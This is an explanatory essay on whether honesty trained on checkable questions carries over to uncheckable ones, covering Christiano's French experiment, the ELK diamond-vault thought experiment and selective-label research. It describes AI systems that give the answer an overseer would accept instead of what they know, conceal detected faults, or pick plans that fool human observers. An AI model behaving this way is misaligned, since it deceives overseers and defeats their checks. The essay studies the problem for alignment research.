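# Whether honesty learned on examples people can check carries over to examples they cannot

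## The question and why it cannot be tested directly

People train AI models to answer honestly by rewarding honest answers, but they can do this only on questions whose answers someone can check. Whether this training also makes a model honest on questions whose answers nobody can check is an open problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

Consider two things a model might tell a programmer. One is that a twenty-line program crashes when its input is an empty list. Anyone can run the program on an empty list and see. The other is that a program of a hundred thousand lines has no faults. One failed test would refute that claim, but no finite set of passed tests confirms it. Even a single function that takes two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a machine trying a billion of them a second would need some 10^22 years.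 (A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but it needs an exact written statement of what the program should do, and most large programs have none.)

The overseer is the person who labels or rewards the model's answers. A case is checkable if the overseer, using whatever tools they have, can reliably tell whether the answer is true. The crash is checkable, but the hundred thousand lines are not, even if the model knows the answer. Honesty transfers when honest behavior trained on checkable cases also appears on uncheckable ones.

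Much current practice depends on transfer. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, Pfau (2025) said that developers by default train on tasks where they have a verifier, use the model on tasks where they have none, and "sort of hope that it works out". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the result from a user's perspective. Work on hard-to-check tasks often seems to go well, but the user later finds that it went much worse. This is one person's impression, and it can only include cases where someone eventually discovered the problem.

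### What training can and cannot reward

A language model is a network that first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. Fine-tuning trains the network further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the overseer gives each question a label, which is the answer the model should give, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, the overseer gives each one a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

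In both forms, the algorithm's only information about the truth is the overseer's verdict. That verdict is correct for the twenty-line program, but on the long program, an overseer who ran five hundred tests and saw no failure would reward the answer "no faults" whether or not it was true.

The reward would also not depend on whether the answer was honest. An answer is accurate if it is true, and honest if it reports what the model itself represents as true. Suppose the program has a fault in line 40,000. A model that reads the program, detects no fault and reports none has given an honest but inaccurate answer. A model whose internal processing has detected the fault, but which still reports none, has given a dishonest answer. If the tests miss the fault, both models get the same reward.

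Published scores often mix honesty with accuracy. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, which announced a test called MASK with over 1,000 scenarios, argues that developers do this when they report more "truthful" models. Once the benchmark separated the two, larger models were not necessarily more honest. Labels on checkable cases have the same ambiguity because they directly reward accuracy, and reward honesty only where the model already knows the right answer.

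Researchers often use a probe to find out what a model represents internally, as opposed to what it outputs. As the model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. A common kind computes a weighted sum, w·a + b, where a is the list of activations, and treats a high value as a sign that, for example, the statement in the text is true. Training a probe doesn't change the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning does. But a probe also needs labels, so we still have to ask whether one trained on examples people can check will work on examples they cannot.

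In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from the open-weight Gemma-3 family to answer the question "did you lie?" about transcripts. They trained on half of their types of lie and tested on the other half. They scored the detectors by AUROC, a common measure that gives the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen truthful answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the types in the training set, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the unseen types it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had no such training.

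The labels in that study were hard to get because, to call an answer a lie, Hopkins and colleagues had to show both that it was false and that the model internally represented the truth. They asked each question neutrally, asked it again under pressure such as a role-play or a threat, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. When they had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed, so some of the failure on unseen types may come from bad labels. The study also concerns detectors of lies, and a model could in principle answer honestly where a detector fails. Still, training on some kinds of dishonesty taught these models rather little about other kinds.

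### What the two sets of cases must have in common

Whether honesty carries over does not depend on how alike the checkable and uncheckable cases look, such as whether both programs are in the same language or both questions ask about faults.

For questions an overseer can check, training searches for a rule that gives the answers the overseer rewards. Honesty carries over only if the same rule also gives honest answers to questions the overseer cannot check, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that it will.

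Honesty learned on short programs can fail to carry over to long ones. A model might learn to report every fault it detects, or only the faults that the overseer would find. On a twenty-line program that the overseer can examine completely, the two rules give identical answers and earn identical reward, so no amount of data from such programs can distinguish them. On the long program, the rules give different answers about a fault at line 40,000 that the model detects but the overseer would not find.

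Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, described the general version of the question in his Alignment Newsletter in July 2021, summarizing work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A model might learn to answer each question as well as it can, or it might learn to give the answer it predicts a human would give. The second rule goes wrong on complex or misleading questions, even if the model has the information to answer correctly. Shah's impression was that many machine learning researchers expect training to find the honest rule because it seems a much simpler way to produce correct answers. Christiano calls this expectation optimism about generalization.

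### Christiano's experiment

Whether that optimism is right is partly an empirical question, and Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposes a way to study it with the models of the time. It starts with a model such as GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations between them. An overseer who knows only English wants the model to answer English questions about French sentences. The model should be able to do this, because predicting French text requires a fair understanding of French, and the model can write in English. Christiano meant this as a small analogue of a system that has built up superhuman knowledge by making predictions, and whose knowledge people would like to access.

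He divided what the model knows about French into categories. The overseer can look up grammar in a textbook and the literal meanings of words in a dictionary. The overseer has no good way to judge tone, for example whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. Christiano drew the situation as a grid:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
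| Model gives accurate answers about it | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick marks something that training has directly selected for. Pretraining ticks the top row, because tone helps to predict the next word. Fine-tuning on the overseer's labels ticks two cells of the bottom row. The experiment tests whether the model then also learns what is in the last cell, without training that directly selects for it. Christiano took the grid from a talk by John Schulman, who had suggested that generalization may be more likely when it means completing a grid like this.

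The grid separates two reasons a model can do badly on new questions, which ordinary tests of generalization do not distinguish. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not report it. Here the top row is already full, so an error about tone suggests a failure to report.

An experimenter can label only grammar and definitions during training and still score the model's answers about tone afterwards, because bilingual people can judge them. This is a held-out test, which withholds known answers from training to stand in for answers nobody can check. Comparing the tone score with the grammar score would mean little, since one category may be harder. Christiano therefore preferred to compare two models on a single category, such as grammar, where only one of them had grammar labels in training. The difference between their scores measures how much worse a model does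 without those labels.

Two commenters under the post pointed out that this difference needs careful interpretation, because labels on tone also teach the model facts about tone and what people mean by the word. One of them added that each cell of the grid is a number between 0 and 1, since GPT-3 probably had an imperfect grasp of tone to begin with. The ideal comparison would be with a model that had received direct supervision without learning anything new from it, but nobody knows quite how to build one. A small difference is therefore good evidence of transfer for that category, but a large one may reflect what the model learned from the labels rather than a failure to transfer.

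Three columns are very few by the standards of machine learning, which usually generalizes best from a great many varied examples drawn in much the same way as the test examples. Christiano wanted few columns, somewhere between three and five. With a thousand categories of question, the next one will probably resemble several that the overseer has already labeled. He thought the real problem looked more like a grid with four columns:

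- questions that people can answer quickly;
- questions that they can answer with careful thought;
- questions on which careful people make mistakes that a really thorough analysis can catch;
- questions that people never get right.

A model trained on labels from the first three columns has to make one large jump to the fourth, without a long series of similar jumps to learn from. Variety within a column might help, but Christiano left that question to be tested by experiment.

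He also suggested other ways to divide the material. An experimenter could supervise German and Spanish and test on French, or supervise sentences up to an eighth-grade reading level and test on college-level ones. If only some divisions allowed transfer, that pattern would itself be informative.

His largest worry was that French is too easy a test. Pretraining data contains text that resembles honest answers to questions about French sentences, and much less convincing nonsense about them. A model might pass for that reason alone, which would not apply to subjects that no human understands. Testing a model that plays Go or StarCraft and answers questions about the game would avoid much of this problem, provided the model had no written commentary on the game to learn from. He was less worried that his categories might not match the division between what people can and cannot answer.

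### Two forecasts

Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at around 50%, which he called a gut sense. He guessed that the plain version of the experiment, with labels on two categories and no training on the third, would fail. The 50% presumably covers versions in which the overseer also trains the model to give at least plausible answers about tone.

One of the two commenters put the probability of a negative result above 80%, "as a really rough number". This commenter had discussed these questions with Christiano before and placed more hope in better oversight than in transfer. The commenter expected the model to answer many questions about tone correctly, and expected the result to impress people, but also expected more plausible-looking wrong answers than a model with direct supervision would give. The commenter thought it irresponsible to rely on such a model for important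 decisions, and was inclined to count the outcome as a failure.

Christiano and the commenter made different forecasts, neither based on an experiment. Different standards for success do not explain much of the gap, because Christiano's was also high. For his purposes, the answers should reflect everything the system knows. The two disagreed about how far training determines a model's behavior on the unlabeled category. The commenter thought the training data was consistent with complete honesty and with any degree of inaccuracy there. Christiano was more hopeful about reports than about decisions. He argued that translating what a model knows into human terms is the same task from case to case, while good decisions follow no such uniform rule.

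### No label where it matters most

The French test works because its overseer is deliberately kept ignorant, while someone else can still mark the answers. In the last column of the four-column grid, nobody can mark the answers, so nobody can compute the score that would settle the question. A held-out test only measures transfer to cases that somebody can check. Anyone who relies on it has to assume that uncheckable cases behave in the same way, and the test cannot confirm that generalization.

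The models tested also differ from the later models that raise the concern. Christiano did not expect a system like GPT-3 to learn to tell people what they want to hear, though he believed that this would eventually become a severe problem. Good results on such a system would rule out more ordinary causes of failure, but not this one. He was also skeptical of anyone who saw bad results and expected transfer to appear later simply because models get smarter. The test uses subjects that the model already understands, so a lack of understanding would be a poor explanation for bad results.

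There are two broad responses. One is to predict transfer by using held-out tests to learn which conditions favor it, then judging whether the real uncheckable cases meet those conditions. The other is scalable oversight, which gives the overseer tools, including other AI models, for judging work that is too hard to judge unaided. Christiano and the commenter agreed that a failed French experiment would count against relying on transfer but not against scalable oversight. They disagreed about how much an overseer would leave unchecked even with these tools.

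## Listing the rules that fit every checked example

To judge whether honesty will transfer, it helps to list the other rules the model could have learned from the same training. For each rule, the list should state what information the model uses, what answer it gives as a result, and at least one case where that answer differs from the honest one. Without such a case, the rule is not a rival to honesty. If a rule gets a checked example wrong, training has already discouraged it.

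Take the program of a hundred thousand lines again. Suppose the code is tidy and well commented, it has passed the overseer's five hundred tests, and the model has detected a fault at line 40,000 that those tests miss. Four rules make a start:

| Rule | What the model consults | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Say what you know (honesty) | Its own representation of the program | There is a fault at line 40,000 |
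| Say what the overseer would conclude (overseer-prediction) | Its forecast of the overseer's verdict | No faults |
| Say what sounds plausible | How people usually describe programs like this | No faults |
| Follow a shortcut feature | A property that went with the right answer in training, such as comments in the code | No faults |

All four rules can earn full reward on short programs if the tidy, commented programs in the training set happen to be the ones that work.

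The overseer can counter the plausibility and shortcut-feature rules by adding the right examples. A tidy, commented, twenty-line program that crashes is evidence against both, and hundreds of these are easy to write. Researchers have also planted misleading features to see which rule a model learns. Overseer-prediction is much harder to counter, because the overseer's conclusion matches the truth on every checkable case, however many or varied the cases are.

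Honesty does not always fit the labels, because the labels follow the truth, which the model may not know. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes an experiment that trained models to give some false answers and then admit to them when asked. One training set contained hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. When the labels for the admissions followed the truth, the training mostly no longer made the model honest in other settings. Basing the labels on the model's own beliefs restored much of the training's effect on honesty. An overseer who wants the model to learn honesty therefore has a reason to drop questions the model cannot answer, even if the overseer can.

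### The diamond vault

The best-known attempt to contrast honesty with predicting an overseer's answers is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In it, an AI runs the security system of a vault that holds a diamond. People can watch the vault through a camera, but the system's actions are often too complicated for them to follow.

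The AI contains a network, called the predictor, that forecasts what the camera will show given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. A search procedure tries many sequences and chooses one whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecasts can look identical in both cases, but the predictor has to account for the picture to forecast the second video correctly, so the information people want, whether the diamond is still there, is somewhere inside the predictor.

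To find out what the predictor knows, developers attach a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on situations in which a weak AI runs the vault, so that people can follow what happens and label the answers with confidence. These situations may include tampering, but only clumsy tampering that anyone would spot.

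Christiano and his co-authors then assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. A reasoner who observes some of the variables can infer probabilities for the rest. The two nets need not contain the same variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for the location of the diamond.

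Two reporters now fit the training data. The direct translator goes through the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond, and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator uses only the actions and the forecast video to compute what a person who saw them would believe.

Training error cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Let z be the predictor's internal state, a the actions and v the video, which the predictor forecasts correctly. The translator answers T(z), and the simulator answers H(a, v). Each label is what a person concludes from the actions and the video, which is also H(a, v), so the simulator's error is zero on every example. The translator's error is zero wherever people get the answer right, because then T(z) = H(a, v), and the developers selected training situations where people would. The two reporters' answers differ only when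 a stronger AI finds a way to tamper that people cannot see. The translator then answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes", so a search that relies on the simulator keeps choosing plans that fool people.

The notation also shows that if people mislabel even one example, the simulator matches the label there and the translator does not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves both points as theorems. It defines an honest answer as the one most probable according to the model's own picture of the world, and it calls a model that gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any one of the models that perform optimally in training may produce the simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and they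 follow a pattern a model can learn, every model that is optimal by the training reward is the simulator.

Neither theorem shows what an actual training run will produce. The result about perfect labels establishes only a possibility, and it assumes that training is indifferent between rules that fit equally well, when real training methods favor some over others. The result about mistakes follows almost directly from the definition of "optimal" when the reward contains errors, and real training stops short of the optimum. Christiano and colleagues expect that a training method with some preference for the honest reporter would tolerate a small rate of error. They think that if it needs 10,000 examples to learn that reporter, it could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They also suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so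 that harmless quirks in the labels stop favoring the simulator.

### Attempts to make training prefer the translator

If the two reporters fit equally well, the developers could add a penalty that is larger for the simulator. The Alignment Research Center invited ideas of this kind in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center awarded 32 prizes, though it had counterexamples even to the winning ideas.

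A penalty on complexity is the obvious way to try to select the translator, but it selects the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. The human simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason, and the size of that model is fixed. The translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, but this specification gets longer as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics, and a question about how many people are in the room. Each extra layer between fields, atoms, molecules and solid bodies makes the translation longer, until simulating a person is simpler.

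Other entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. This was meant to favor the translator, which can tell a safe diamond from a theft hidden by a hacked camera even when the video is the same. The simulator must give the same answer in both situations. But a simulator can also earn the reward by adding noise. It uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the video, so its answers vary with the state but are unrelated to what happened to the diamond.

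*ELK Proposal*, a forum post subtitled "Thinking Via A Human Imitator", proposes forcing the predictor to do part of its thinking inside a simulated human mind. The predictor encodes its situation into that mind, lets it reason for a while, and decodes the result. The idea is that the simulated person can only do useful work if the predictor tells them what is really going on. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the encoder could instead show the person feeds from imaginary extra cameras, rendered faithfully from what the predictor knows. In training, these feeds would give an accurate picture. Later, a thief might do something that would have fooled the imaginary cameras too, and the person would again believe the diamond was safe. The post's author accepted this counterexample and put 90% on every simple design having one like it.

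Hubinger's objection adds the rule of reporting what a few more sensors would show, which few people would have listed at the start. Any list of rival rules will probably miss some like it. The counterexamples are not a reason to give up on a particular model, because under the center's method a proposal fails if it breaks in any coherent scenario, however unlikely. The test is this strict because the aim is training that works whatever the network learns internally. Even by that standard, Christiano gave the problem perhaps a 50% chance of being solved.

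A counterexample applies to a real model only if the condition it depends on holds for that model. The objection to simplicity, for instance, depends on translation being more complicated than simulating a person. If a simple probe can extract the truth from a model's activations, that condition looks doubtful, at least for the kind of question the probe covers.

### A reporter that reasons on its own

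*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, another forum post, argues that the human simulator's basic fault is that it works out answers for itself and never reads the predictor. Imitating human reasoning is just one way a reporter can do that. Readers tend to picture the human simulator as a reporter that aims to please, a misunderstanding that the post says this discussion invites.

The post also considers a model trained without the predictor, directly on questions with perfect human answers. This model could learn either to figure out the answer or to predict what people think. The post favors the first, because predicting people adds a step. Even if human-style reasoning is the easiest way to the answers, a model can use that reasoning without also representing the fact that it is human. But even a model that figures out the answer would fail on questions far beyond people, since nothing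 in its training gave it the ability to answer them. In the vault example, the predictor has that ability, so a reporter that ignores the predictor loses the only thing that could make its answers better than a person's.

In the programming example, this adds a fifth rule to the table. The model detects the fault at line 40,000 while reading the long program. But when asked about faults, it runs through a checklist that was enough for twenty-line programs, finds nothing, and answers "no faults". That answer is dishonest, even though no part of the process predicts the overseer's response or tries to please the overseer.

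Overseer-prediction produces errors where the overseer would err, and in the same direction. A checklist produces errors wherever it doesn't cover what the program does, including false alarms that the overseer would never raise. Mistakes that match the overseer's therefore give a tester evidence for overseer-prediction, while mistakes that only become more common as programs get harder fit the checklist better.

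The post is less convincing as a reason to stop worrying about overseer-prediction. It argues that figuring out the answer is simpler than predicting the overseer, but it assumes perfect labels and concedes that human biases in the labels would push a model toward predicting people. It also concedes that the predictor may already represent what people think, and that this might be easier for a reporter to read than the facts.

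### A worked example

In this invented example, an overseer has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and can check 600 of them. Honesty and overseer-prediction give the same answer to all 600. They agree on 300 of the other 400 and differ on 100. The overseer trains a model, finds that it does well on the 600, and wants to know which rule it follows.

Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(the model's answers, if honest) / P(the model's answers, if overseer-predicting)

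The two rules recommend the same answer on each of the 600 questions, so whatever the model said was equally probable under both. The fraction is therefore 1 for each question, and the product of all 600 fractions is also 1. This means the test doesn't change the odds between the two rules. If they were nine to one before, they are still nine to one. A score of 600 out of 600 can still rule out a great many other rules.

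We can now add 20 new questions that the overseer misjudged at first and settled later, for example by waiting until the program crashed. The model sees only what the overseer saw at first. An honest model should give the settled answer whenever it knows it, which we assume is 80% of the time. A model that predicts the overseer's first verdict should usually give the wrong answer, but we assume it mispredicts the verdict and gives the settled answer 20% of the time. Each settled answer then multiplies the odds for honesty by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each wrong answer divides them by 4. If the model gives 16 settled answers and 4 wrong ones, the odds for honesty are multiplied by 4^16 / 4^4 = 4^12, which is about 17 million.

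That figure overstates the evidence because it treats the questions as independent. Suppose they come in five groups of four near-copies, and the model gets four groups right and one wrong. Then there are five pieces of evidence instead of twenty, and the odds change by a factor of 4^3 = 64. That is still strong evidence from so few cases, and it shows how much more informative these questions are than the 600.

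But a third rule is to predict what the better-informed overseer would conclude after the crash. The settled answers are that overseer's conclusions. This rule fits the 600, and if the model forecasts the overseer correctly 80% of the time, the rule fits the 20 exactly as well as honesty does, so the 20 don't change the odds between the rule and honesty.

The 20 questions still reduce the expected number of dishonest answers. Suppose the better-informed overseer would get 70 of the 100 disputed questions right, so the third rule departs from honesty on only 30. If the three rules are equally likely at the start, the expected number of dishonest answers among the 100 is (0 + 100 + 30)/3, or about 43. After the 20 questions, the original form of overseer-prediction is very unlikely, and the expected number falls to about 15, or about 16 with the cautious factor of 64 instead of 17 million.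 Almost all of the remaining dishonest answers expected come from the third rule.

Christiano and colleagues met the same obstacle with the vault. They considered having a person operate it, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one, an observer who thinks of only a few others will miss it. The operator's labels would rule out a reporter that simulates this observer, but not one that simulates an observer patient enough to check all hundred. Such a reporter will still miss an attack that depends on physics no person understands.

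Repeating the process with more careful overseers does not obviously solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center received several proposals to train on a series of increasingly careful overseers, H(1) to H(N), in the hope that the model would extend the series to the truth. The model might instead learn to answer as H(M), an overseer slightly more careful than H(N) who can still be fooled. Tagging each label with its position in the series rules out a model that always answers as H(M), because the model must also reproduce the earlier overseers' mistakes. The center then worries about how the model will respond to a tag that no real overseer produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a recent method along these lines, which gives the model information about the quality of oversight during training and prompts it in deployment to answer for an ideal evaluator. The method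 works only if the model takes "ideal" to mean correct, and the labels alone cannot establish that.

### Does pretraining already favor honesty?

If the labels don't change the odds between honesty and its best rival, the outcome depends on what those odds were beforehand. Optimists about transfer think they favored honesty, because pretraining has already taught the model a great deal about the world, and connecting its answers to that knowledge should be a smaller change than learning to predict the overseer from scratch. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible, and say that the most natural way for the model to answer may be to translate its understanding into human language.

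One problem with the argument is that the model may not have to learn to predict the overseer from scratch. A language model learns in pretraining to predict what people write, and becomes very good at representing what they believe. Fine-tuning could connect the answers to that representation just as easily. The vault report discusses this possibility in an appendix but sets it aside, on the view that training could favor a simulator even without this head start.

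*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly tests whether pretraining favors true answers. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, but smaller models did not favor the correct solutions. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored below 50%, from 43.5% to 48.8%, because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

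Human mistakes look more like the consistent kind. People who misjudge a program tend to do it for the same reasons, and those reasons appear throughout the text that models learn from. If Krestnikov's result carries over, pretraining would help honesty against scattered slips but do little against the shared misconceptions that overseer-prediction would repeat. It is far from certain to carry over, because the models were tiny, the subject was school mathematics, and no fine-tuning for honesty took place. The pattern also had an exception, since one single-rule error of a different design lost to the truth, with the correct answer at 55.6% in the largest model tested on it. In larger models, with up to about 3 billion weights, Krestnikov varied how the wrong answer in the training data was chosen. When a model could learn the pattern behind the choice, the correct share fell from 5 points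 above the neutral level to 7 below, though the correct answer still beat that particular wrong one.

Optimists sometimes add that honesty learned early will last, because keeping it takes only small updates while switching to another rule takes a large one. The Alignment Research Center considered a version of this argument in which developers train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. In its counterexample, a predictor acquires a second, quite different model of the world. The new model contributes little at first, but an honest reporter needs a complete new translation for it from the start. Adding a human simulator for just that part may be the smaller update, which would leave the reporter honest about some things and not others.

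Pretraining is also less steady than the argument assumes. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, from many points in their pretraining. In one test, the prompt gives examples of claims that are obviously true or obviously false, then asks about claims where appearances mislead, such as the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Judging claims by truth and judging them by plausibility both fit the examples, but only judging by truth gives the right answers on the test. The models did not steadily improve but moved back and forth between the two rules as pretraining went on, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

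Scores can swing sharply during training. In a test where the example answers run 1, 2, 3 but the correct answer to the next sum is not 4, the larger OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Larger models followed the deeper rule more often, but their scores swung in the same way on harder tasks.

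Most of these tests used prompts, so they show which rule a model picks up from a few examples, not which one fine-tuning would instill. But Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned different copies on the same insecure code to see whether bad behavior would spread to unrelated questions. Some copies became measurably worse, and others became slightly safer. The pretraining argument treats the starting odds as a property of pretraining in general, but on this evidence they may depend on the week the developers stopped pretraining.

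## Comparing the checkable cases with the rest

A rival rule does harm only where its answer differs from the honest one, so the damage depends on how common such cases are among the questions nobody can check. An overseer can look into this before training, by comparing the checkable cases with the rest. For programs, five properties seem worth comparing:

- Difficulty: a fault in a long program may involve two parts that are thousands of lines apart.
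- Subject: short programs are often exercises, such as sorting a list, while long ones run payment systems.
- Type of question: "Does it crash on an empty list?" concerns one input, and "Does it have any faults?" concerns all of them.
- Balance of true and false answers: perhaps half the short programs in the training set work perfectly, but hardly any program of a hundred thousand lines does.
- How often a shortcut feature coincides with the truth: passing five hundred tests is strong evidence that a short program works and much weaker evidence for a long one.

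Researchers can compare the checkable and uncheckable cases by line count and subject, but not by the balance of answers or the reliability of a shortcut. Those two properties depend on the true answers, which are missing for the uncheckable cases.

### Why checkable cases are not a random sample

If checkable cases were a random sample of all cases, the overseer could measure everything on them and assume the rest were similar. Research on the selective labels problem shows why that assumption often fails. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes come from people judges chose to release.

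D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a consultant on small loans. Repayment records showed whether borrowers defaulted on loans that a loan officer had approved but the AI system would have refused. There were no such records for applications that the officer had refused but the system would have approved, because those loans were never made.

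A common correction is to reweight the data. If the overseer checked one in ten medium-length programs, each checked program can count ten times, to represent itself and nine unchecked ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions for getting a single estimate from such data. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether a label is missing must be unrelated to what the label would have been. Every kind of case must also have some chance of getting a label.

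Both assumptions look doubtful here. Nobody has fully checked a program of a hundred thousand lines, so there are no checked examples of that kind to count more heavily. Overseers also choose what to check partly from information the model never sees, such as a customer's complaint. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that if such unrecorded information is related to the true answer, adjusting for the recorded features leaves a bias. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when all the relevant information is recorded.

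The bias can be large enough to reverse a model's predictions. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms to predict whether a patient would have a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. This label existed only for patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive test. Among tested patients, the models' AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770. For untested patients, they used a substitute outcome, a major cardiovascular event within 30 days, and the AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478. Guessing would score 0.5, so the models tended to rank lower-risk patients above higher-risk ones.

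The proposed explanation is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. When the ECG is normal, a doctor will order the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as the patient's symptoms, and many of these patients do have disease that the ECG missed. A normal ECG can therefore be a sign of disease among tested patients, and a model that learns this pattern will give the wrong warnings about untested patients.

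Schubert and colleagues also simulated the process. In the simulation, 90% of patients with invisible disease have an alarming sign that the model cannot see, as do 10% of the other patients. Doctors test 90% of patients who have the sign. Of those who don't, they test 5% if the ECG is as normal as possible and 90% if it is as abnormal as possible. For a patient with the most normal ECG, the chance of a test is therefore:

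- with invisible disease: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815
- without it: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

By Bayes' rule, the odds of invisible disease among tested patients with this ECG are about 6 times (0.815/0.135) the odds in the whole population. With the most abnormal ECG, the chance of being tested is 0.9 with or without invisible disease, so the odds don't change. When 70% of all disease was invisible, even a perfect estimate of risk among tested patients had an AUROC of only 0.38 among untested ones. Reweighting by the true chance of a test, which includes the hidden sign, prevented this reversal in ranking, but reweighting by the ECG alone did not.

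Training on a different label helped with the real patients. Three models, each trained on a different definition of heart attack, had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients. A fourth, trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310. All four were evaluated against the same substitute outcome, so that outcome cannot fully explain the reversal.

An overseer could produce the same effect with programs by checking every untidy program but checking a tidy one only after a customer complains. Most of the tidy programs in the training set would then have faults, and some of these faults would depend on the customer's settings and not show in the code. A model trained on these labels might learn to report faults in tidy programs. This is another reason to leave out questions that the model cannot answer.

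The model's answer can also affect whether anyone can check it. If the model reports a fault at line 40,000, the overseer can look there, but a report of no faults gives the overseer no particular place to look. False alarms then reduce the model's reward while most missed faults do not, so training favors "no faults" whenever the model is unsure. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a similar loop, in which people are accepted based on a model's score and outcomes exist only for those accepted. In its simplest example, training only on accepted cases leads to the wrong model.

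### When the inputs change and when the link changes

Sometimes the uncheckable cases have different inputs from the checkable ones, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers is the same. Tian (2024) calls this covariate shift in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides. At other times, the relationship itself is different, which Tian calls posterior drift.

Whether a program has a fault depends on its full text in the same way at any length. So if a model reads the full text and reports what it detects, moving from short programs to long ones changes only the inputs. If the model relies on test results instead, the move changes the link between those results and whether the program has a fault, because passing five hundred tests is weaker evidence that a long program is free of faults. Whether two sets of cases are similar enough therefore depends on what the model relies on, and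 the same two sets may be similar enough for honesty to carry over but not for a shortcut to keep working.

### The standard bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a yes-or-no classifier can do when it moves from one set of cases to another. Without a term that shrinks as the samples grow, the limit is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

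Here S is the source, the set with labels, and T is the target, the set without them. For this problem, S is the checkable cases and T the uncheckable ones. The rule that the model has learned is h, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target. The terms on the right are:

- ε_S(h), the error rate of h on the source.
- ½d(S, T), a distance between the two sets. Take any two rules that the model could have learned, and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. The distance is the largest difference that any pair of rules gives, and it lies between 0 and 1.
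- λ, the error rate on S plus the error rate on T for whichever single rule makes this sum smallest.

The proof compares h with that best single rule, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the distance, their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

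We can apply the bound to the earlier example of 1,000 questions, of which the overseer can check 600. Suppose the model knows every answer, so that answering honestly produces no errors and λ is 0. A model that gets all 600 right also has a source error of 0. But honesty and overseer-prediction give the same answers on the 600 and different answers on 100 of the other 400. The distance is therefore at least 0.25, and the bound allows an error rate of at least 25% on the 400. A model that predicts the overseer would have exactly that error rate, so the bound is correct but doesn't rule out such a model.

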